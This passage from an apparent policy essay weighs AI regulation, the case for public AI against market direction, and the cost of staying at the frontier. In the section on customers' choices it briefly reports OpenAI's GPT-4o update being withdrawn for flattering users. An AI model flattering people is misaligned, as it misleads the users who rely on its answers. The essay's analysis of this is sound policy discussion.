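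Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but labelling rules do not slow frontier model development. Amodei's June essay proposes a more ambitious answer, in which democracies would form a coalition with compatible safety standards, share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough for other countries to join. The plan assumes that governments can control where chips go, and the coalition would take time to build. Until then, the objection about foreign rivals remains the most serious objection to the common-rule argument.

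### Can competition reward safeguards?

Law would be less necessary if markets rewarded caution. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they can, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a company becomes known for a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason. Amodei asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Since AI researchers are scarce, a company that ignores what they want may lose them.

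The evidence for this comes mostly from Amodei, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* notes that other laboratories have published safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but adds that regulatory pressure on all of them could explain the resemblance. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers keep paying Anthropic premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. They may value the company's caution, or they may tolerate it because its models rank near the top of most benchmarks.

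*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to show that an AI provider may invest too little in safety even when its business customers have good reason to invest. The provider supplies AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency gains an advantage over its competitors by having fewer accidents. But if safety work costs the provider $10 million and saves the agencies $15 million, and the provider can recover only half of that saving in higher fees, it loses $2.5 million. A legal minimum raises safety investment in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which may harm people who are not customers of the provider or the businesses it supplies.

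Aviation offers some support for Amodei. Will Hunt, a researcher at Berkeley, interviewed experts about AI in the industry and found few signs of a race to the bottom but some signs of a "(long, slow) race to the top", according to an abstract that Longterm Wiki reproduces. But aviation companies compete under a strict regulator, so their caution does not show what competition would achieve alone.

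Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has made some sacrifices, including delaying the training of its next model. But in February 2026 it dropped a pledge never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Frontier Voices records. The Race to the Top is most plausible for practices that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see. The case for a common rule is stronger when a company would have to hold back a profitable model, which is expensive.

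### The June 2026 proposal and its author's interest

Amodei's June essay proposes such a rule, with the FAA as its example. An outside evaluator would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) adds that the duties would fall on developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

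Under this system, the laboratory whose model helps cybercriminals would no longer have to decide alone what to do. Evaluators would report the danger, the agency could bar the model until the staff had fixed it, and the rival's model would have to pass the same tests. The proposal would have much less influence on what companies build, because a model that flatters its users, or one that lets a medical practice dismiss most of its doctors, would pass all four tests.

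It also depends on competent, independent evaluators, and Anthropic concedes in its framework that there is no mature system of them yet. Karpf notes that supervisors work inside banks because the law puts them there, and doubts that evaluators inside AI companies could stay independent without the same legal backing. An official regulator can also grow too close to an industry. The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees and grounded the aircraft only after China and Europe had.

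Amodei has a large interest in the outcome. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and Sacks accuses the company of using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic favours exemptions for smaller companies and less capable models. Frazier reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. The two-company game shows that a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so a fairer test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would bind it.

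A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress did poorly on that test. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The June framework had listed court enforcement as one option among several. It had also suggested licensing evaluators, whereas the draft let them certify themselves.

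Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, though he prefers the draft's provisions on company security. He thinks the draft reads as if business interests prevailed over safety concerns, but also as if the company feared a hostile administration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. The company has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

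CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have become law in the United States, while the most demanding ones have failed. This is the pattern we would expect if the capital argument is right, because legislators who fear losing investment would choose rules that cost companies little. Legislators may also have thought it was too early for stricter rules. Amodei held that view until the dangers became clearer, so whether stricter bills pass from now on will be better evidence of what holds legislators back.

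## The cases for public AI and for leaving direction to the market

A law like the one Amodei proposes can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not make anyone build a useful model that nobody will pay for. Supporters of public AI want governments to build such models. They accept much of the capital argument, including its claim that developers who take private money also take on private aims, and conclude that the public must fund an alternative. Some defenders of markets describe the industry the same way but are content with it, because investors' plans depend on what customers choose to buy.

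### What advocates want governments to build

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called on the US government to fund and direct its own language models. A single training run for a competitive model then cost more than $100 million, which a government could afford as well as a large company. The government would not have to make chips or own data centres. Schneier and Sanders thought simpler policies were inadequate. A government that only bought access to private models would not know in detail how companies had trained them, and could not change how they were trained. Nonprofit developers might mean well, but their donors and leaders can change course without asking the public, as Schneier and Sanders think happened at OpenAI.

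In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) write that a public developer could use only properly licensed data, choose a model's size by balancing cost against usefulness, and offer the model at cost, as a utility does. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for such projects, adds that the funding must last, so that no private owner can later close off what the public has paid for. It also argues that regulation, like a car's brakes, lets a society slow down but not steer.

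Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want new rules as well as public models. One such rule, structural separation, would stop a company that supplies essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. American law once stopped railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal, because a railway could otherwise ruin a rival coal company by charging it more. A similar rule for AI might stop a cloud-computing company from developing its own models.

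Most of these advocates want a counterweight to private companies, not a state monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public and private systems to exist side by side. In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) advise governments to support alternatives and reduce their dependence on a few suppliers, rather than compete with commercial systems or join their race. But they also want at least one fully open-source model, with published training data and code, whose abilities approach those of the best private systems. These aims conflict to some extent, because a developer that has to keep up with improving private systems has joined the race, even if its own model is less capable.

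In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders go further and propose turning the two companies' research teams into national laboratories and running their computing operations like water or electricity utilities. The proposal applies only if investors lose faith in the companies, and it would leave other private laboratories free to compete.

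### How a public model could influence private ones

A public model could limit what companies charge even if few people used it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company charges $20 a month for an AI assistant and a public agency offers a plainer one for $9, which is what it costs to run. If customers think the company's assistant is worth $4 a month more than the public one, they will switch if the company charges more than $13. If they think it is worth $15 more, the limit rises to $24 and the company can keep charging $20. A public model therefore has to be fairly good before it affects anyone's prices. It would also have no effect if competition had already brought the price down to $10.

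A public model could also set a standard of conduct. Companies often tell legislators that a requirement would be impossible or too expensive to meet. If a public laboratory had already trained a good model on licensed data, or one that did not flatter its users, legislators could check the companies' claim against the laboratory's results and accounts. The Public AI Network hopes that companies will adopt such practices voluntarily or that governments will require them.

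Sitaraman and Pascal see benefits even if the government uses its models only internally. A department that can do a job itself can turn down an expensive bid, and its engineers can tell whether a contractor's product works. They compare this with defence contracting, where the US government has few alternatives and so keeps buying from companies whose systems arrive late and over budget. The Public AI Network expects some public engineers to move later to regulators and private companies, and to take their standards with them. But companies pay much more than governments, so a public laboratory might end up mostly training future staff for companies.

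Public developers could also work on problems that offer little profit. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that technology companies have spent billions of dollars deciding which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving benefits for military veterans. The Public AI Network suggests a medical model for people who have little access to doctors. Hospitals that hesitate to give patient data to a company might share it for a clear public purpose. The group also wants models for languages that commercial developers neglect.

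Public AI would have less effect on the pace of development. In the earlier game, two companies choose whether to delay a dangerous model. A careful public laboratory would leave both with the same reason to release early, unless it drew away enough customers to change the payoffs. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) therefore presents public AI as an addition to direct regulation. The case for public AI is strongest as a way to influence what developers build, and rules would still be needed to govern the pace of development and protect third parties.

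### Customers' choices as public influence

Defenders of markets object to the contrast between "the market" and "the public", because customers are members of the public too. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Each of them could switch to a competitor on any day, while a voter chooses a government every few years and has to accept its policies as a package. Markets can also serve minorities. If one customer in twenty wants an assistant that gives blunt answers, a company can make money by supplying it without the other nineteen having to agree.

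In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes markets as a "discovery process" in which companies try competing ideas and learn which ones work. He argues that under government control, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. In their 2026 Minnesota Law Review essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib agree that nobody can make such decisions reliably, because even leading experts disagree about how AI will develop. They think the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

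This is a good reason not to put one agency in charge of the whole field, but a weaker objection to a public laboratory that makes one more bet. Thierer's main targets are "hard" nationalisation, or outright government ownership, and "soft" versions, in which the government takes a share of companies or their profits. He accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A public model that people are free to ignore would not replace the discovery process, although taxpayers would bear the loss if it failed.

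It can also be hard to learn what customers want from their behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it was too flattering. Defenders of markets can point out that complaints led OpenAI to fix the problem within days, without any new law. Yet Goldstein and Salib cite the episode as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model less useful. People may reward a flattering answer at first but dislike a flattering assistant on reflection, and a company that measures only the first reaction would then misjudge what they want.

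### Is competition strong enough to keep companies responsive?

Customers have little influence if they have no other company to switch to. Korinek and Vipra feared that an early lead in AI could grow until nobody could challenge it. Goldstein and Salib reject this prediction, arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly (an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than two).

Their argument begins with the size of the market. They compare the high cost of training a frontier model with what customers will pay, using rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models for users and $13 billion in revenue for 2025. A newcomer that could win a reasonable share of such a market would have good reason to pay the entry cost. Computing costs have since grown much larger, but the argument depends on the ratio of cost to revenue, which need not rise as costs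 do.

They also think that following is much cheaper than leading. According to an estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Ability also rises slowly with compute, so a developer that spends a tenth as much can come fairly close to the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024. V3 performed far better than the original GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that other developers can now use the results without paying for that research again.

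Korinek and Vipra had also expected leading companies to benefit from their users' data. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less now, because developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company can create good problems and ways to check the answers without having many users. They add that customers may pay for two assistants if one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics.

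Recent history supports them. In 2017 Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing power than any newcomer, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), while the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025.

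The evidence against a permanent monopoly is stronger than the evidence against lasting power for a small group. By the essay's own count, only three or four companies work at the frontier. Ability rises slowly with compute, but that does not show how much customers will pay for a small improvement. Someone who wants help with a birthday speech may be happy with last year's model, while a bank looking for flaws in its software before criminals find them may insist on the best. If enough customers are like the bank, the leading companies could still earn a disproportionate share of revenue and increase their lead in spending.

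Goldstein and Salib also only partly support letting markets direct AI. They oppose price controls and similar remedies for monopoly, but they conclude that governments "can and should" regulate AI to reduce serious risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that people cannot control. They also favour more public governance of AI companies' decisions and broad sharing of the gains, preferably through ordinary regulation and taxes.

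Strong competition might make those rules more necessary. The essay describes a hypothetical 2045 in which four leading AI companies each have $10 trillion in yearly revenue and a profit margin of 1 per cent, or $100 billion. Most of the benefit would go to customers and the wider economy. But if one company adopted a safeguard that raised its costs by 2 per cent, and customers would not pay for it, its costs would rise by $198 billion and its profit would become a loss of $98 billion. A company with a higher margin could absorb the expense. In a market this competitive, a rule would have to require the safeguard of all four companies, so that they could all raise their prices.

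Schneier and Sanders agree that the leading models are nearly interchangeable and that free competitors are only months behind. They fear that private investors will therefore never recover their money, and they want the state to be ready to step in. Goldstein and Salib expect the same competition to pass most of AI's benefits to society. In either case, a public model is less needed to keep prices down, and the case for it depends more on how it behaves and which needs it serves.

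### Whose wishes purchases express

Customers with more money have more influence over what companies build. A chain of hospitals might pay $5 million for a system that helps it collect bills, while 100,000 patients who want help contesting mistaken bills might be able to afford only $10 each, or $1 million in all. A developer with time for one product would probably serve the hospitals, even if the patients needed help more. In an election, though, the patients would heavily outnumber the hospitals' managers.

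Cheap models reduce this problem. The patients may be able to use a free model that a developer trained for richer customers, and a charity could adapt it to their needs. But if contesting bills required abilities that no large customer wanted, the free model might not have them.

An AI system may also affect people other than its buyer. A clerk has no say when an employer buys software to replace them, and a cybercriminal's victims have no say in the criminal's choice of model. Goldstein and Salib recognise that the market fails to account for such harms, and Thierer leaves room for rules that apply to everyone. Their disagreement with advocates of public AI over these harms is therefore largely about the remedy. A public counterweight alone would be a poor remedy, because the criminal could keep using the private model.

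### State power and liberty

Thierer lists speech and freedom among the things that government control of AI would endanger. This objection would apply even if governments were very good at building AI. A company can overcharge its customers or misuse their secrets, but a government can also search their homes and imprison them, and people can leave a company more easily than a country. While companies control the most capable AI, an official who wants to use it against critics needs help from someone who might refuse, tell a journalist or go to court. Under a state monopoly, the official might not need anyone's help. AI could also do the work of clerks and police officers, who have limited surveillance in the past because there were too few of them and sometimes because their consciences held them back.

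Advocates of public AI acknowledge that a government could abuse it. Sitaraman and Pascal note that the US government spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* describes how China's government tasked Alibaba, Huawei and other large companies with developing products that support state surveillance. The Chinese example complicates both sides' arguments, because these companies are nominally private. Private ownership protects liberty only where the law also protects owners who refuse a government's demands.

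A private owner's power to refuse a government can also be troubling. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink satellite service from Ukrainian forces during an attack. They see a danger in letting one unelected person undermine a government's policy in a war. Someone more afraid of governments might value that same power. The liberty objection relies on the assumption that private owners' refusals will stop abuses more often than they obstruct legitimate decisions. Whether that is true depends on who the owner is and which government they face.

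A public model that competes with private ones threatens liberty much less than a public monopoly would, because people who distrust it can use another. If the agency publishes the model's parameters, people can also run it on their own computers, where no official can see their questions. But criminals can do the same, and can remove the filters that block dangerous requests. Publishing the parameters may therefore give users the most protection from the state but leave others least protected from misuse.

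Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for the most dangerous systems raises the opposite problem. If AI far beyond human ability appears, they want government experts to deal with it first, probably in a classified facility. They argue that governments have long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples, and that public employees answer to Congress and the press. However, reporters cannot visit a classified laboratory and few legislators can learn much about one, so secrecy would improve security but weaken the accountability that is supposed to justify public control.

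Public bodies also have their own interests. An agency may want a larger budget, and a minister may want a model that describes the government's record kindly before an election. Companies can influence officials too. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, which responds to a senator's proposal for public shareholding, warns that AI companies that give the government shares will expect favourable policies in return. Thierer has a similar worry about "soft" nationalisation, although the essay favours public AI and he does not.

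Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, answer that public bodies in a democracy can be corrupt, but voters have a way to control them. Elections are a crude tool for this, since people cannot vote on an AI laboratory's behaviour alone. A laboratory that ministers cannot instruct is safer from political abuse but harder for voters to control. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge this tension in the Swiss public model Apertus, whose scientists have deliberately kept political institutions out of their decisions. Sieker and colleagues describe another approach from the Mozilla Foundation, which wants AI to have many independent sources of support so that neither large companies nor governments can decide its future alone. They find that Mozilla does not explain how to end the current dependence on a few companies.

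### The facts in dispute

The argument that public AI would keep prices low is weakest when public AI is cheapest to build, because both depend on how far a model can fall behind the leaders and still satisfy most users. If a year's delay hardly matters to users, a government could build a useful model cheaply, but private followers could too, and they would probably keep prices low without it. If users insist on the newest model, frontier companies will have more power over prices and a public competitor will be more valuable, but it will also need a frontier budget. The arguments about conduct and unprofitable needs do not have this problem, since even strong competition may not ensure good conduct or meet those needs.

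The two sides also disagree about whether public spending would add to AI development or divert it. Goldstein and Salib expect a public laboratory at the frontier to take engineers and chips that private companies would otherwise have used, and they mention reports that Meta offered engineers pay packages of $100 million. Sitaraman and Pascal deny that public AI would crowd out private investment. The answer depends on supply. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, each chip the government buys leaves one fewer for companies. If government orders lead manufacturers to build more factories, both can have more chips in a few years. People who want slower commercial development may not even object to diversion. The two sides largely agree on a laboratory for goals that the market neglects, since Goldstein and Salib support one too.

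It is also unclear how much of AI's harm falls on people who are not customers, and how much of that harm courts and regulators can make companies pay for. If companies have to pay for most of it, customers' choices within the law may direct AI tolerably well. But if investigators can seldom trace the harm to a model, prices will still leave out much of it, however many companies compete.

The liberty objection depends on how governments behave over time. Public broadcasters and research laboratories offer some evidence about whether a state can pay for an institution without controlling what it says or studies. A general-purpose AI system would be a harder test, because the same model could answer a citizen's medical question and help the police read that citizen's messages.

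## How much capital the frontier needs and whether the need could fall

The training run that Schneier and Sanders thought a government could afford in 2023 cost a little over $100 million. Anthropic now spends about that much on computing every day. The first figure covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Staying at the frontier for a year also means paying for experiments, models that are never released, staff, and inference for customers. Matching a model that someone else released a year ago costs far less, and most claims that AI is becoming cheap are about this kind of catching up.

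### One training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 45 models from late 2015 to 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. They estimated the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, counted only the value this equipment lost during the training run, and added the cost of electricity. In their model, hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear, so a three-month run on $100 million of new equipment would cost about $8 million before electricity.

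The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero was the most expensive model of 2017 by this method, at $600,000, and GPT-4 cost $40 million. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A simpler calculation from cloud rental prices gave similar growth but costs about twice as high. People who quote more than $100 million for GPT-4 are probably including some of the staff and experiments. In a closer study of four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues found that researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent.

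The machines that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run. They could do other work afterwards, but someone had to provide the $800 million first, so the purchase price matters more to the argument about capital than the cost of the run. If a laboratory rents its chips, the cloud company has to provide this money instead.

Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026. Each year, training compute grows fivefold and a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance, which would imply cost growth of about 3.4-fold. The cost of the most expensive known run has risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 after inflation, or only about a doubling each year.

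One reason may be that companies now disclose little about their largest models. Companies have also moved compute out of the final training run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks a larger run would have taken longer, and that market pressure made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

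### A year at the frontier

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about $500 million of that $5 billion, or a tenth, went on the final runs of the models OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and final runs made up only 22.6 and 12.3 per cent of it. A government that budgeted for just one final run would therefore leave out most of the research spending needed to decide what to run.

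OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $70 billion. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. Adding ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion at the same price, and much of that money would have to come from other companies and their lenders.

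Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for that quarter and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of compute. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic has in effect committed itself to growing.

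Compute now takes a larger share of these budgets than staff. According to Epoch AI, an optimistic Anthropic projection for 2025 put total expenses at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training compute, $2.7 billion for inference compute, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

A public laboratory might not need this much capital. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and a laboratory without a billion users could avoid most of that expense. But if OpenAI divided its compute the same way in 2026, research and training would still cost about $25 billion, more than seven times what the US government spent on AI research outside defence in fiscal 2025. The public laboratory would also lack the income that comes from serving users.

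### How long the spending can keep growing

Even the largest laboratories use a minority of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were installed and running. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers with the 16 million.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of 16 million |
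|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 per cent. If chips took six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used about half of them. The rest probably served smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos, among other uses.

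A laboratory can grow faster than the chip industry only while other users still have capacity it can take over. Epoch AI illustrates this with two laboratories that together have 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84 per cent after five. Before the end of the sixth year it would pass 100 per cent, which is impossible.

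The limit could come sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If the world's total grew at that rate while the two laboratories kept quadrupling their compute each year, their share would double in about a year and a half.

After that, the laboratories could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. From the $1 trillion that Epoch AI assumes for 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

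Progress would continue even if spending levelled off, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. Followers might also have time to catch up with a leader that could no longer multiply its compute, which would weaken the tendency of a lead in compute to grow. Until spending levels off, the leaders' demand can make chips more expensive for everyone else. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

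### Why catching up is cheap

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known evidence that the need for capital could fall. The company's figure of just over $5 million for the final training run is about 2.8 million hours of chip time multiplied by a rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out staff, the purchase of the chips and, as critics pointed out, earlier research. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million if each one cost $30,000. If the final run made up as small a share of research computing at DeepSeek as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole effort took between $25 million and $60 million of compute. Even that is about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent in the same year.

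MiniMax and Z.ai also spent far less than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. A follower that learns from publications, rumours or the leading model's behaviour needs fewer experiments, so it should use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

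Some followers copy more directly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation saves the follower money only because another company has already paid to develop the stronger model, so there would be no new frontier models if every developer relied on it.

Better training methods help both leaders and followers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four or five each year, although the factor could be from 1 to 10. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

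Open-weight models spread these savings to people who cannot train a large model themselves. In 2025 Epoch AI expected frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year. The lag depends on the task, as British and American government testers found when they compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers also set 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser component. The best closed models could run arbitrary code in about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 in none.

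Training a model across many sites could also help. It could pool chips that universities and small companies already own and reduce the need for a single site with a gigawatt of power, though it would not reduce the number of chips a model needs. The chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine them only occasionally. In their tests this reduced communication about 500-fold. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, though that model is much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

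### Whether efficiency makes the frontier cheaper

A developer with a more efficient method can train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. Companies competing for the lead have so far chosen the better model and raised their budgets as well.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The study may overstate how much the size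 of the final training run matters now, because its last top-scoring model was GPT-4.5 and OpenAI then used a smaller final run for GPT-5.

By a rough calculation, matching last year's frontier model costs about a twentieth as much as training a frontier model today. Suppose a frontier run now costs $400 million. If frontier costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a run cost about $115 million a year ago. Since then, better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of four, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, so matching last year's model now costs about $19 million.

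However, a follower that kept spending $19 million a year would fall about five months further behind the leader each year. Better methods and chips would make its budget go six times as far each year, but the leader would gain the same advantages and also spend 3.5 times as much as the year before. To stay one year behind, the follower would have to multiply its budget by 3.5 every year.

The calculation also assumes that better methods help small developers as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against this. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from small models, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. They also found that the LSTM, an older design,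 needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

They extended this pattern to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales. Developers working at small scales gained less than 100-fold. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimate for large budgets is a long extrapolation. It also excludes methods introduced after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale.

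If they do, the follower in the example might get a twofold gain from better methods instead of a fourfold one. Matching last year's model would then cost $38 million, which is still much cheaper than leading. But a small laboratory would have more trouble finding the next important method, because a method that works best at a large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

The cost of staying at the frontier depends on what the leading companies choose to spend, not on a fixed technical requirement. If they all halved their compute budgets, AI would advance more slowly, but the same companies could still lead. The first premise of the capital argument, that frontier AI needs vast amounts of compute, is therefore partly a result of the competition described in the fourth premise. A limit on every company's compute, like the one in Gan's model, would lower the cost of staying at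 the frontier as well as slow progress.

### Which public purposes need the frontier

A government could serve many public purposes without matching the leading developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to extra compute diminish so much that developers with limited budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this happens depends on the metric.

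One analysis considers a leader whose compute always grows faster than a follower's. If performance has a ceiling, such as answering 100 per cent of questions correctly, the performance gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no ceiling, the gap generally closes only when performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Performance that rose as slowly as that function would require a developer to square its compute for each equal gain.

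A gap between two models that is hard to notice on short tasks can be large on long ones. By one estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose the leader always has 90 times as much compute as the follower. When the follower gets 90 per cent of answers right, the leader gets 95 per cent. When the follower later reaches 99 per cent, the leader reaches 99.5 per cent. The gap has shrunk from five points to half a point, and an office that wants short letters translated may no longer notice it. But at these rates, if a task has a hundred steps and every one must succeed, the follower will complete it 37 per cent of the time and the leader 61 per cent.

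Some tasks need only good-enough performance, including translating letters, transcribing hearings, helping people fill in benefit forms and checking hospital bills. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models offered 90 per cent of the leading models' capability at one-sixth of the cost. A public agency could often use a mid-tier model for these tasks or adapt an open-weight one. A model for a neglected language probably needs good examples of that language more than record amounts of compute.

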